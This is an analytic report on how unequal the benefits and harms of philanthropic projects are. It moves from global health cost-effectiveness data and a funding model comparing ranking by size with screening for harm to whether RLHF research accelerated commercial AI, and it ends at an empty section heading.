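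Researchers told Todd that the better programmes' figures should be cut by at least half, and possibly by a factor of ten or more. Another researcher, Greg Lewis, calculated that if the estimates correlate at 0.9 with the true values, the top programmes' real cost-effectiveness is about half the published figure. Todd repeated the calculation with a correlation of 0.5 and got a 50-fold reduction. He thinks 0.9 is too high for DCP2, but takes the second result only to show that the correction can be very large.

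Malaria bednets provide a test of these estimates. DCP2 put them at 90 DALYs per $1,000, which made them the eighth most cost-effective programme. The charity evaluator GiveWell has since studied them for years, and in 2022 it estimated that one leading bednet charity could save a life for just under $5,000 in some countries. Counting a life as 30 DALYs, this is about 6 DALYs per $1,000, a fifteenth of DCP2's figure. It is barely above the old median of 5, but nobody has examined the median programme as carefully, and its figure would probably fall too. Some of the decline happened because other donors had already paid for the best opportunities, but Todd thinks most of it came from errors in the early estimates.

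The estimate for deworming fell even further. DCP2 put it at 333 DALYs per $1,000, and GiveWell now rates deworming about as highly as bednets, mostly because of a small chance that it greatly raises people's incomes later in life. Both programmes remain among the best that GiveWell knows of, so the rankings were useful even though the estimates were far too high.

Hindsight exaggerates the differences in another way. If a thousand people buy lottery tickets and one wins, the payoffs are extremely unequal, but every ticket was worth the same before the draw. Some of the programmes in these collections may have looked equally promising when they began. *Steelmanning the Case Against Unquantifiable Interventions* points out that deliberate searching can also mislead. People keep trying new programmes and slowly abandon the ones that fail, so the programmes they end up studying will include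 unusually many from the far end of the distribution. This can make the distribution look heavy-tailed even if it isn't.

After allowing for all this, Todd guesses that the top 2.5% of measurable programmes in a field are 3 to 10 times as good as the mean, compared with 8 to 20 times in the raw data. He considers the lower end more likely. With equal funding, the top 2.5% would then produce 7.5% to 25% of the total benefit, compared with 20% to 50% before the correction. In a survey that Todd cites, the median estimate among global health experts was that the best charity is 100 times as cost-effective as the average one. But that estimate is for the single best charity, and the question did not specify which kind of average it meant.

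### From health programmes to research

Todd's data also omit research and advocacy, which are hard to measure, and he agreed in the discussion of *Data on how much solutions differ in effectiveness* that they therefore understate how much projects differ. He guesses that including such work would widen the spread by another factor of 2 to 10, making the best projects in a field about 10 times as good as the mean, and perhaps as much as 100 times. He says he based this guess on his impressions rather than on data.

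There are some reasons to expect the effects of research to be very unequal. In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka found that the number of authors who had published *n* papers fell roughly in proportion to 1/*n*². For every 100 authors with a single paper, about 25 had two, four had five, and one had ten. A small minority of papers also receives a large share of citations. But people cite papers they used, papers they disagree with and papers they mention only in passing, so citation counts are at best a rough guide to magnitude. They don't indicate sign, since a paper that helped to bring dangerous AI sooner could be among the most cited in its field.

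Another reason is that a project's value often depends on several factors multiplied together. An alignment result helps more if it addresses an important problem, if it works well, if AI developers adopt it, and if nobody else would have found it for years. A project that is three times as good as a typical one on all four factors is worth 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 times as much. If any factor is zero, the project achieves nothing. Multiplying many independent factors tends to produce a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve and the values themselves have a heavy tail. Most of the collections in Todd's review look roughly lognormal.

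However, the lottery problem is worse in research than in health, because a bednet does much the same thing each time and a research project is supposed to discover something new. Suppose that one of 100 proposals will eventually do 1,000 units of good and the rest will do nothing. A funder who can't tell which one it is should value each proposal at 10 units, and has no reason to rank them. If the funder can narrow the winner down to 20 proposals, each of those is worth 50 units, five times the average. The benefit of attending to magnitude depends on how much of the difference between projects funders can predict, which may be a small part of the difference that eventually appears.

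Sempere (2022), in *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, asked six researchers from the effective altruism movement to compare 15 very different research documents in pairs, estimating how many times as valuable one was as the other. Each spent an hour or two on the task. Their estimates differed greatly from one another, and a single researcher's estimates also varied greatly when similar comparisons came in a different form.

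They also disagreed about how unequal the documents were. Fin Moorhouse's values for the best and worst differed by a factor of about 130,000, while Gavin Leech's differed by a factor of about 4 trillion. Leech's ratio was some 30 million times as large as Moorhouse's, a disagreement far larger than the entire range of DCP2. The documents were meant to be very different, so their range of values is a poor guide to the range in an ordinary pool of grant proposals. But the disagreement suggests that any one person's ratios don't deserve much trust. Sempere concluded that effective altruists may have relatively undeveloped views about how valuable different projects are.

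Later that year, in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*, Sempere (2022) asked six researchers to compare the value of the nine large AI safety grants that Open Philanthropy had made in 2018. This time they could give a range for each comparison instead of a single number. The average of one participant's range put the 2018 class of an AI fellowship at more than 600 times the value of a Stanford grant for research on machine learning security.

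Five of the researchers also valued the grants by two methods, giving a 90% confidence interval each time. For five of the grants, this produced 25 pairs of intervals, each pair from one researcher valuing one grant. In nine pairs the intervals did not overlap, which means that at least some of them were much too narrow. Sempere thought the procedure might be useful for quick evaluations and for finding disagreements. For important decisions he recommended slower methods, such as modelling explicitly how a grant is supposed to have an effect.

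Better statistics can help combine such answers. In *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons*, Moss (2022) proposed a model for turning the researchers' comparisons into a value for each item. But ratios are awkward when a project might do harm, because asking how many times as valuable one project is as another assumes that both do good. The usual way to average ratios is to take a geometric mean, which multiplies the values together and takes a root, and this breaks down if some values are negative. People discussing these experiments ran into this problem because some of the average values were not positive.

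Vague questions are also a problem. A commenter on *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* objected that nobody had defined what it would mean to improve government policy on AI by 5%, and thought almost any clarification would change the estimates drastically.

In health, researchers can eventually check an estimate against the number of people who fell ill. Ruby (2024) argues in *How do we know that "good research" is good?* that research on aligning superintelligent AI can't yet be checked this way, because no such system exists to test it on. The field instead relies on the opinion of good researchers, whose reputations depend on the opinion of other good researchers. A respected project may be very valuable, but its reputation is only indirect evidence of that.

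Nobody has measured how value is distributed across alignment projects. Many people in the field believe that a handful of researchers will do most of the good, and evidence from science in general makes this plausible. Any specific estimate, such as that the best alignment project is worth 100 times the average one, is a guess.

### The other heavy tail

The arguments so far concern how much good the best projects do. In *Counterproductive Altruism*, Kokotajlo and Oprea (2020) ask whether the worst projects are equally extreme. They begin with what they call the heavy tail hypothesis, that the best causes and charities do orders of magnitude more good than average ones and account for a large part of all the good that altruists do. They contend that three arguments effective altruists have given for this hypothesis also support a heavy tail of harm.

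One of these arguments relies on examples of extraordinary success, such as the eradication of smallpox, which Ord estimates has saved more than 100 million lives for less than $15 each. The same argument applies to harm, since some well-meant efforts have gone very badly. But examples show only that extreme results are possible, not how common they are.

Another argument relies on systematic collections of evidence, like those Ord and Todd used. It applies here only to the extent that the collections contain large harms, which varies a great deal between fields.

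The remaining argument is that charity is an inefficient market. Investors quickly buy up an outstanding financial opportunity, but nobody has the same incentive to find an outstanding charity, so very good opportunities can remain unfunded for years. The argument also applies well to harm. Donors usually don't experience the results of their gifts, and the people who do can't withdraw the funding, so a harmful programme can survive as long as it appeals to donors.

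The most persuasive of the further arguments that Kokotajlo and Oprea add concerns crowding out. Anyone who pursues a big goal might discourage a more competent person from pursuing it. If that person would have succeeded, the loss is as large as the success would have been. For example, suppose that achieving the goal is worth 1,000 units, and that a new team has a 5% chance of achieving it when nobody else would have and a 2% chance of displacing somebody who would have succeeded. The team's expected value is 50 − 20 = +30 units. The possible harm is as large as the possible good but less likely. Christiano also found crowding out the most plausible explanation when he imagined that his own research had done harm.

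This argument depends on there being room for only one team. A bednet charity that finds another already working in a district can move to the next one. Other researchers have more trouble working around a group that has become the accepted authority on a problem or has absorbed most of the people able to work on it.

They also use the multiplication argument. The effectiveness of even a simple charity is the product of many independent factors, so they expect the distribution to be at least as heavy-tailed as a lognormal one. This argument is incomplete when applied to harm. The factors that make some bednet programmes much better than others are positive or zero, so multiplying them can't give a negative result. A programme can be harmful only if something else reverses the direction of its effect.

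Some projects could easily have a heavy tail of harm as well as of benefit. For example, the influence of a campaign to change AI policy might depend on the skill of its staff, its connections and its timing. If there is an 80% chance that the policy it favours is good and a 20% chance that the policy backfires, harm of any given size is a quarter as likely as benefit of the same size. Anything that makes the campaign more influential lengthens both tails. The multiplication argument therefore supports a heavy tail of harm for projects that gain influence and might use it wrongly, but gives much less support for one in projects that simply work or don't.

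They also argue that, without specific research into a project, a reasonable person's uncertainty about its effects will cover many orders of magnitude, and that there is no reason to assume the range excludes harm. This is correct, but it describes what people know before they investigate, and is little evidence of how many projects are actually harmful. It also gives no reason to favour one unexamined project over another, as Christiano said of unforeseeable effects in general.

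At least one cause of the heavy tail of good results does not apply to bad results. People look for excellent programmes to copy and expand, but nobody deliberately does the same for harmful ones. People also shrink the bad tail when they recognise harm and stop it. This protection is weaker if the harm is slow or hard to trace, which is what people fear from research that speeds up AI.

If both tails are heavy, the worst projects in a category matter as much as the best. Suppose a category contains 99 projects that each do 10 units of good and one that does 2,000 units of harm. The category as a whole does 1,010 units of net harm. Kokotajlo and Oprea therefore reject a claim by the philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, that the value of a category is roughly the value of its best member. They also point out that stopping someone else's disastrous project would be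 one of the best things an altruist could do. An altruist who wants to have the largest possible effect may therefore do best by studying harmful projects.

### Start-ups and anti-unicorns

The researcher Jan Kulveit reached a similar conclusion by comparing altruistic projects with start-ups. Start-up investors expect most of their companies to fail and hope that a rare "unicorn", a start-up worth more than $1 billion, will cover the losses. This works because a failed company's value usually can't fall much below zero. An investor who puts $1 million into each of 100 start-ups can lose everything on 99 of them and still double the total if the last one returns $200 million.

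Projects that aim to influence the long-term future have no such limit. Kulveit argued that a small team, or even a small funder, can do harm many orders of magnitude larger than the project. If 98 projects achieve nothing, one "unicorn" does 200 units of good and one project does 300 units of harm, the portfolio has made the world worse despite containing a unicorn. Kulveit called such harmful projects "anti-unicorns".

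He also thought that the most harmful projects might be the ones that succeed by ordinary standards, with competent teams that change the world in a way that is wrong for reasons nobody noticed. This would make investors' usual methods unreliable. Trying many things produces more anti-unicorns as well as more unicorns, and checking that a team can carry out its plans shows only that its effects will be large. Kulveit concluded that grantmaking in this area is harder than in many others, but stressed that he was not telling people to stop starting or funding projects.

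Start-ups can be anti-unicorns too, because limited liability caps investors' losses but not the harm to everyone else. Investors in FTX could lose only what they had put in, but its customers also lost money, and its collapse damaged causes unrelated to cryptocurrency. Investing and grantmaking differ in whose losses the decision-maker counts. An investor calculating a return can reasonably ignore the harm a company does to strangers, but a philanthropist who did the same would be ignoring the purpose of the grant.

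Kulveit's argument also had few examples. When a reader asked for some, the best-known case people offered was a small outreach organisation whose conduct had taken up an estimated several weeks of senior people's time. That harm is real, but far smaller than what he had in mind. A much more serious candidate is the role of people worried about AI safety in founding today's leading AI companies, though people still disagree about whether its effect was good or bad.

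### How common are large harms?

If the heavy tail of harm is real, it should appear in the measured data. Harmful programmes were rare in the health collections but made up between 10% and 20% of programmes in social policy and education. The largest collection, from the Washington State Institute for Public Policy, covers about 370 American programmes, and about 70 of them, or 19%, left people worse off.

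The harms were also very unequal. For each dollar spent, the median harmful programme did about 80 cents' worth of damage and the average one about $8. The worst 2.5%, only about two programmes, did about $140. Kokotajlo and Oprea predicted this pattern. However, the harmful tail was much smaller than the beneficial one. The average beneficial programme produced $22 of benefit per dollar, and the top 2.5% produced $360.

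If each programme received a dollar, the 300 or so beneficial ones would do about 300 × 22 = $6,600 of good and the 70 harmful ones about 70 × 8 = $560 of damage. The harms would cancel only about 8% of the benefits. Making every harmful programme harmless would raise the average benefit from about $16 per dollar to about $18. The harms would cancel the benefits completely only if the average harmful programme were about 12 times as damaging.

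These figures support the view that fear of harm gets too much weight, but they may not apply to alignment research. Researchers don't choose programmes to study at random. Trials are expensive, so a programme that gets one usually has serious backers who expect it to work. Medical treatments have often passed safety tests before anyone asks whether they are cost-effective. Health programmes may therefore look safe partly because somebody has already screened them for harm. If so, their record is not an argument against screening.

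The studies may also miss harms outside the outcome they measure. For example, a count of DALYs won't show that a foreign-funded clinic has led a government to spend less on its own health service. *Effective altruism's blind spot*, a commentary on global health, argues that effective altruists systematically underestimate such side effects. Todd likewise suspects that a significant fraction of international development programmes do harm that the data don't show.

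Alignment research also resembles social policy more than medicine in that the worries about it are mostly about how people will respond. A bednet with a hole in it leaves a family roughly where it started, but social programmes work by changing what people do, and people can respond in the opposite way to the one intended. Alignment research might similarly lead to extra investment, or a safety technique might make a company confident enough to release a system. If social policy is the better guide, something like one project in five might do harm, although most of the harms would be small.

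Collections of this size also can't rule out rare disasters. If one project in 1,000 were disastrous, a random sample of 370 would contain no disasters 69% of the time, and a sample the size of DCP2 would contain none 90% of the time. To cancel an average benefit of $16 per dollar, such a project would have to do about $16,000 of damage per dollar spent, or $160 billion for a $10 million project. It is hard to imagine a school programme doing that much damage, but many alignment researchers fear an AI catastrophe so much larger that a project could do that much expected harm by making it only slightly more likely. A project that made the catastrophe slightly less likely could do as much expected good, and these samples would probably have missed it too.

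## When does ranking by size beat screening for harm?

A funder with limited time could spend it estimating how large each project's effect would be, or working out whether the effect would be good or bad. A simple model, made up for this report, shows when each is the better use of the time. Its numbers do not describe real grants.

### The model

Suppose a project's total effect is *S* × *M*, where the magnitude *M* is always positive and the sign *S* is +1 if the project does good and −1 if it does harm. A harmful project then does as much damage as a good project of the same size does good. The crowding-out argument in *Counterproductive Altruism* has this symmetry, since a team that displaces a better one loses as much as success would have gained. Suppose also that every project has the same probability *p* of being good, whatever its size.

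*M* has a lognormal distribution, scaled so that the average project has a magnitude of 1. The standard deviation of the natural logarithm of *M*, written σ (sigma), measures how unequal the projects are. A project one standard deviation above the median on this logarithmic scale is 1.6 times as large as the median if σ is 0.5, 2.7 times if σ is 1, and 7.4 times if σ is 2.

Suppose two funders can each afford a tenth of the projects and care only about the average result. Funder A knows how large each project's effect is but not whether it is good or bad, and backs the tenth with the largest effects. Funder B knows only whether each effect is good or bad, and picks at random among the good projects. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* also judges grants by their average result, rating two hypothetical $1 million grants as equally promising when one is certain to prevent 500 deaths and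 the other has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000.

B earns 1 unit per project, because the good projects have the same average size as all the projects. A's projects have a larger average size, *r*, but only a fraction *p* of them do good and the rest do harm. A therefore earns *pr* − (1 − *p*)*r*, or (2*p* − 1)*r*, per project. This is more than B's 1 unit when

*p* > ½(1 + 1/*r*).

The remaining step is to find *r*. Sims (2020), in *Advanced Macro*, gives a general formula for how much of a lognormal total lies above a cutoff. For the largest tenth it becomes

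*r* = Φ(σ − 1.28) / 0.1.

Here Φ(*x*) is the probability that a random draw from a standard bell curve is below *x*, and a tenth of draws are above 1.28. The σ appears because weighting each project by its size moves the bell curve of logarithms σ standard deviations to the right. Φ(σ − 1.28) is therefore the share of total magnitude in the largest tenth of projects, and dividing it by 0.1 gives their average size.

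| σ | Share of total magnitude in the largest tenth | *r* | A beats B when *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 22% | 2.2 | 73% |
| 1 | 39% | 3.9 | 63% |
| 2 | 76% | 7.6 | 57% |

If projects are very unequal in size, A needs only slightly better than even odds of doing good to match B. At the threshold for σ = 2, about 43% of A's projects do harm. A does roughly 4.3 units of good and 3.3 units of harm per project, while B does 1 unit of good and no harm, so the two have the same expected value. Someone who thinks that causing harm is worse than failing to do an equal amount of good would prefer B.

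### Plausible values of σ

Household income is a familiar comparison. Schield's *Statistical Literacy and the Lognormal Distribution* shows that σ can be calculated from the ratio of the mean to the median, using σ² = 2 ln(mean/median). American households had a mean income of $86,220 and a median of $61,713 in 2017, so σ was about 0.8. If alignment projects were as unequal as household incomes, A would need *p* to be above 66%.

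Scientific papers are a little more unequal. *Universality of citation distributions and its explanation* (2020) reports that citation counts are close to lognormal across many journals and fields, with σ between 1 and 1.2. If citations were a good guide to magnitude, the threshold would be 61% to 63%.

Global health programmes are even more unequal. *Effectiveness* (2015), a blog post, fits a lognormal curve to the DCP2 estimates and finds a standard deviation of 0.93 in base-ten logarithms, which is a σ of 2.1. Schield's formula, applied to the mean (23) and median (5) of the same estimates, gives a σ of 1.7. The threshold is 56% or 57% either way.

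Choosing a lognormal curve makes little difference here. *Charity Cost-Effectiveness Really Does Follow a Power Law* tests 93 estimates from the third edition of the same reference work and finds that they fit a power law, which has an even heavier tail, with an exponent of 1.11. The estimates fit a lognormal curve just as well. That power law would also give a threshold of about 56%. The two curves differ mainly in the far tail, so the choice would matter more to a funder looking for the single best project in a thousand.

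All of these health figures are estimates, and errors in them make projects look more unequal than they are. In the same post's simulation of this effect, if the typical estimate were off by about 100%, a measured exponent of 1.11 would correspond to a true exponent of 1.8, a thinner tail. The threshold would then be between 59% and 64%, depending on the exact form of the power law.

Brian Tomasik argues that the true differences are even smaller, at least in the expected value that a well-informed person would assign. He thinks charities within a field probably differ by less than a factor of five. One reason is that every charity has side effects, and a charity that is far ahead on its main goal is rarely as far ahead on everything else. In his example, one charity is 1,000 times as good as another on the main measure, but only 147 times as good after he adds three kinds of side effect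 to each, some of them harmful. He also expects outstanding charities to attract other donors, which reduces the difference that one more donation makes.

If projects at the 90th and 10th percentiles differ in size by a factor of five, σ is about 0.6 and the threshold is 69%. Tomasik's argument about other donors is weaker for research that most donors find strange or hard to judge. Even on his figures, size still matters, since A would still be the better choice if 70% of projects were good.

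### How much of the field the funder can afford

The budget also affects the threshold. If σ is 2 and A can fund only the largest 1% of projects, *r* rises to about 37 and the threshold falls to 51%. If A can fund half the projects, *r* is slightly less than 2 and the threshold is 76%. Most of the extra projects are small, so ranking by size raises the average less.

A donor choosing one project out of a hundred has more reason to rank by size than a foundation that funds half the field. Philanthropic money for AI safety has grown several-fold since 2024. Unless the supply of good proposals grows as quickly, the largest funders will gain less from ranking by size, which will make screening for harm relatively more useful to them.

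### What each kind of knowledge adds

Funders A and B each know nothing about one of two things, the sign of a project's effect or its size. A real funder usually knows a little about both and has to decide which to study further. The table gives the average result per project, when σ is 2, for funders who know neither, one or both. The funder who knows both backs the largest good projects, up to the same budget.

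| What the funder knows | *p* = 80% | *p* = 55% |
|---|---|---|
| Neither size nor sign | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Sign only (Funder B) | 1 | 1 |
| Size only (Funder A) | 4.6 | 0.76 |
| Both | 6.4 | 4.7 |

When 80% of projects are good, learning the signs raises A's result from 4.6 to 6.4, about 40%. Most of this gain comes from not funding the harmful fifth of the largest projects, which alone would raise the result to 6.1. The rest comes from spending that money on the next-largest good projects. Learning the sizes helps B much more, raising its result more than sixfold.

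When only 55% of projects are good, the harm from A's bad projects almost cancels the benefit from the good ones, and learning the signs raises A's result about sixfold. The signs are worth even more as a share of the budget, because a funder who has less money but knows both sign and size can drop the smallest projects first. At 80%, A could give up 70% of the budget to learn the signs and still come out slightly ahead. At 55%, A could give up 99%, because the few largest good projects in a big field would do more good than A's whole original selection does on balance. The signs are worth still more if the odds are barely above one half, which is where Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, puts them. At 51%, A gains only 0.15 units per project without knowing the signs.

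Giving What We Can's *Estimating the Effectiveness of DCP2* (2012) made a similar calculation for information about size. It assumed that donors give $530 million to whichever programme DCP2 ranks highest, and that a further $100,000 pays for an accurate assessment of one more programme, drawn at random from a lognormal distribution. All the money moves to the new programme if it proves better than the current best, which happens only occasionally. On average, a dollar spent on assessment would prevent 89 DALYs, compared with 0.33 for a dollar spent on the best programme already known.

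According to the post, the first figure would probably fall considerably once the model allowed for mistaken assessments. The figure is also proportional to the amount of money given because of the recommendation. The value of studying signs grows with the money at stake in the same way. A careful investigation of whether a line of research does harm is worth far more to a funder about to spend $100 million on it than to one considering a $50,000 grant.

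If a funder can estimate *p* separately for each project, the best rule in this model is to rank projects by (2*p* − 1) × *M*. A project of size 10 with a 55% chance of being good scores 1, the same as a project of size 2 with a 75% chance. *Assessment of AI safety agendas*, an online forum post, proposes a similar approach, which adds uncertainty about the sign to the usual criteria for choosing a problem: its size, how neglected it is and how easy it is to solve.

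The factor 2*p* − 1 also shows where more study would help. Raising *p* from 55% to 60% doubles a project's expected value, while raising it from 90% to 95% increases that value by only an eighth. Small doubts about a project that is almost certainly good are therefore hardly worth investigating, unless the possible harm is much larger than the possible benefit.

### Errors about size and about sign

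The comparison so far assumes that each funder makes no errors about the one thing it knows, but real estimates can be wrong in sign or magnitude. In *Beyond Power Calculations*, Gelman and Carlin (2014) call an estimate with the wrong sign a Type S error and one that exaggerates an effect a Type M error. They recommend that researchers work out the risk of each when they design a study, because small, noisy studies are prone to both.

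Suppose the random errors in A's size estimates are as large as the real differences between projects, so both have a logarithmic standard deviation of 2. Some projects will then be in A's top tenth only because A overestimated them. The true average size of the top tenth falls from 7.6 to about 5.5, and the threshold rises from 57% to 59%. If the standard deviation of the errors doubles to 4, the threshold rises to 64%.

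A's position is therefore fairly secure against bad estimates, as long as A doesn't take them at face value. With the smaller errors, and estimates that are right on average across all projects, the top tenth would appear to have an average size of 9.4. This overestimate is an example of the optimizer's curse, and it matters when a funder compares a speculative project with a safer one. Coefficient Giving suspects that its models are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, and considers this a practical reason to favour lower-risk grants, even if a riskier one looks better in theory.

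B's errors matter too. Suppose 55 of 100 projects are good, the other 45 are harmful, and B judges each sign correctly 80% of the time. B approves 44 good projects and 9 harmful ones. These 53 projects do a net 35 units of good, or 0.66 per project. If A knows the sizes perfectly, A averages 0.76 per project and is now ahead. But if A's estimates have the smaller errors, A averages only 0.55, and B is ahead again.

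Judging a project's sign correctly 80% of the time is probably harder than estimating its size to within a factor of ten. Size depends partly on things a funder can see beforehand, such as the importance of the problem and the skill of the team, but sign may depend on how investors and rival companies react. Screening is therefore less useful than the original model implies, though how much less is unknown.

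### If the largest projects have the least certain signs

The model's most doubtful assumption is that size and sign are unrelated. A theorem that nobody uses can't do much harm, but a method that every AI company adopts may change how fast the whole industry moves. Kulveit was worried about this second kind of project, where a competent team could change the world in the wrong way.

Suppose 80% of all projects are good but only 55% of the largest tenth are, with σ still at 2. A backs only the largest tenth, so its result falls from 4.6 units per project to 0.76. B's result falls from 1 to 0.77 because the good projects now include fewer large ones. B is slightly ahead, but A would win easily if 80% of the largest projects were good too.

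A should therefore look at the share of good projects among those it would fund, rather than the share among all projects. It also doesn't need to know every project's sign. If A checks the signs of only the largest tenth, refuses the harmful ones and leaves the rest of the money unspent, it gains 4.2 units for each project in the original budget. A funder who knew the size and sign of every project would gain only slightly more, about 4.8.

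The projects that reach a funder may also be worse than average because other people have already turned them down. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016) shows that when several well-meaning people can each take a step that affects everyone, and each acts on their own judgement, someone will take the step more often than is best, because one overly optimistic person is enough.

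For example, suppose 80% of projects are good and each funder, judging independently, gets the sign right 70% of the time. Two funders reject a project as harmful, and a third judges it to be good. If the third funder doesn't know about the rejections, the project seems to have a 90% chance of being good. Given all three judgements, the chance is 63%. The lower figure applies only if the other funders rejected the project as harmful. Foundations turn down many proposals because they have better ones, and such a rejection is little evidence about the sign.

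### Unequal gains and losses

The model also assumes that gains and losses are equally large. Ranking by size becomes more attractive if harmful projects tend to do less damage than good projects do good. This was true in the American social-policy data, where the average harmful programme did roughly a third as much harm per dollar as the average beneficial one did good. If harms tend to be larger than benefits, A does worse and could do more harm than good on average, even when most projects are good. B's result is the same in either case, because B never funds a harmful project.

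Kulveit's objection to copying start-up investors therefore also applies to A. A comment on *High-risk high-reward philanthropy* extends the objection to the popular comparison of looking for excellent projects with prospecting for gold, because nobody can find a negative amount of gold.

Coefficient Giving considers how much a project would achieve if it fully met its long-term goals and how much damage it could do if it were badly misguided. It looks for projects whose partial success would be very valuable and whose worst case is "acceptable". This is a sensible shortcut when nobody can put a probability on every outcome, but it leaves out how likely the worst case is. Applied strictly, it would reject any project that could conceivably lead to disaster, which could include most of the important AI research.

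### Harm that nobody can undo

The expected value of funding a project now leaves out the option of learning more first. Suppose a project has a 60% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 40% chance of doing 10 units of harm. Funding it now has an expected value of +2. But if a small trial could reveal beforehand whether the project would do good or harm, at a loss of 1 unit, the funder could go ahead only if it would do good. The expected value would then be 0.6 × 10 − 1 = +5, so waiting for the trial is better even though the project is worth funding now.

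Economists call this a real option. Their standard result is that a firm should usually demand more than a positive expected value before making an investment it can't reverse. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how companies adopt AI, distinguishes waiting from running a pilot, because only a pilot shows a company how the technology works in its own organisation. It also repeats a warning from earlier research that a decision made in stages is an option only if the decision-maker has a real right to stop, a limit on the possible loss and a meaningful choice to make later.

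Funders often can't undo the effects of a research grant. They can refuse to renew it after a year, but can't withdraw a method that the researchers published in the meantime. A pilot lets a funder stop before harm is done only if its results stay private until somebody has judged whether they are dangerous, or if it is too small to produce anything that would matter to AI developers. This strengthens the case for screening projects whose main output is a widely useful technique, but hardly affects the case for screening those whose worst outcome is a wasted year.

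*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models a society that learns about an irreversible technology partly by using it and partly by letting time pass. Using it is risky, but waiting delays the benefits. Holding back now is valuable because it preserves the chance to stop later if the technology turns out to be too dangerous.

The same paper nevertheless describes the 2023 public call to pause giant AI experiments as premature in hindsight. Its reasons are that more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and that building them has taught people a great deal. The second reason is stronger, because a few years without a disaster is weak evidence against a rare and permanent harm. Those years would probably have looked much the same if the danger were real.

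### The facts that would settle it

The case for ranking by size is strong if alignment projects are about as unequal as health programmes and clearly more than half of the largest ones do good. It is weak if a funder can predict only small differences between projects, or if the largest projects are about as likely to do harm as good. Better data on ordinary projects would help a funder judge the differences in size but not the odds among the largest projects. Even if 90% of projects in a field are harmless, the total effect of a few very influential ones could be about as likely to be bad as good.

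The most useful evidence about whether alignment research helps or harms comes from the lines of research that have most influenced AI development. RLHF has been the most influential, and people who know its history well still disagree about whether it has left the world better off.

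## Did alignment research speed up the AI race?

In *What just happened?*, Ngo (2026) argues that people trying to make AI safe did much of the work that produced today's chatbots, and that they helped OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic push ahead in the name of safety. He saw some of this himself after joining DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021. He does not claim to know whether the acceleration was bad for the world, because he doesn't trust his own reasoning about consequences on that scale. He is more confident that many of the people involved deceived themselves about their reasons.

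### From video games to ChatGPT

Christiano (2023) writes in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that he first wrote about RLHF in 2015 and began working full-time at OpenAI in 2017. He thought learning from people's ratings was the simplest plausible way to align an AI. He expected trouble once systems became too capable for people to judge, and he wanted to work on fixes. But most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought training on expensive human ratings was impractical, so he first had to show that it worked.

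The first experiments used simple simulated robots and Atari games. Christiano tried a language model in mid-2017, but the prototype wasn't promising enough to expand. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI around then, was more optimistic about language models and started a larger team. That team finished its first RLHF project in 2019. When Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over the team and refined the method until it seemed ready for commercial use. He left OpenAI at the start of 2021.

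His former colleagues used the method to build InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 language model that follows instructions. They hired 40 contractors to write examples of good answers and rank the model's own answers (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). They first trained GPT-3 to imitate the examples, a step called supervised fine-tuning, then applied RLHF using the rankings. When both models had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. On tasks where the answer should come only from a supplied text, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3's.

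RLHF also made the model worse on several standard language tests. Ouyang and colleagues called this an "alignment tax" and removed most of it by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training. Checking RLHF for capabilities externalities by comparing scores on ordinary benchmarks, as Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend, might therefore have made it look harmless, even though it affected AI progress most by making language models pleasant enough to sell.

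OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Ngo traces it to WebGPT, a system that answered questions by browsing the web. John Schulman, who worked on WebGPT, argued that a model that could look things up would be more honest, and several researchers who cared about alignment joined the project. A researcher who was around the team later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". UBS analysts estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users two months after its launch, making it the fastest-growing consumer application in history.

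### Did ChatGPT need RLHF?

Christiano thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only by supervised learning on good conversations. In his view, it succeeded because it was easy to use and because the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become.

Ngo replies by citing InstructGPT's best-known result, that people preferred a model with 1.3 billion parameters to one with 175 billion. He describes the larger model as GPT-3 with supervised fine-tuning. If this were right, using RLHF instead of supervised fine-tuning, which Christiano considers an adequate substitute, would have helped more than making the model over a hundred times larger.

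But the larger model in that comparison was GPT-3 without any fine-tuning, so the hundredfold result measures supervised fine-tuning and RLHF together and can't show how much RLHF added. The confusion probably comes from a chart in which Ouyang and colleagues show how often people preferred each model's answers, including plain GPT-3's, to those of a 175-billion-parameter supervised model.

A less famous but more useful result from the same paper is that people preferred InstructGPT to a baseline, apparently the supervised model, about 73% of the time. If the two models were equally good, the figure would be 50%. This is a clear advantage for RLHF, but supervised training might still have produced a popular chatbot.

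The researcher Beth Barnes also suggested that InstructGPT may have learned to please the particular people who rated it. Ngo later accepted that accounting for this could greatly reduce the hundredfold figure. However, Ouyang and colleagues found that contractors who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had, so the model had not merely learned the tastes of a few individuals.

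Two later OpenAI models give some further evidence. OpenAI trained one model for developers by supervised learning on highly rated answers, then used RLHF for the next version, released days before ChatGPT. Christiano had seen comparisons suggesting that the RLHF version was a real but modest improvement. But OpenAI may have changed other things between the two versions, and ordinary tests don't show how a chatbot behaves when people try to provoke it.

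Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which became known as Sydney, behaved so erratically in early 2023 that Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, called it economically unviable. He and Ngo both treat it as a sign of what happens without RLHF. But Habryka was relying on another writer's guess about how Microsoft had trained it, and someone else in the discussion thought Microsoft had simply done the supervised training badly. One participant suggested that RLHF improves a model's good answers only a little but does much more to prevent bad ones. That would explain why Christiano saw a small improvement in quality while companies saw RLHF as what made a product fit to release.

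### Larger models in the name of safety

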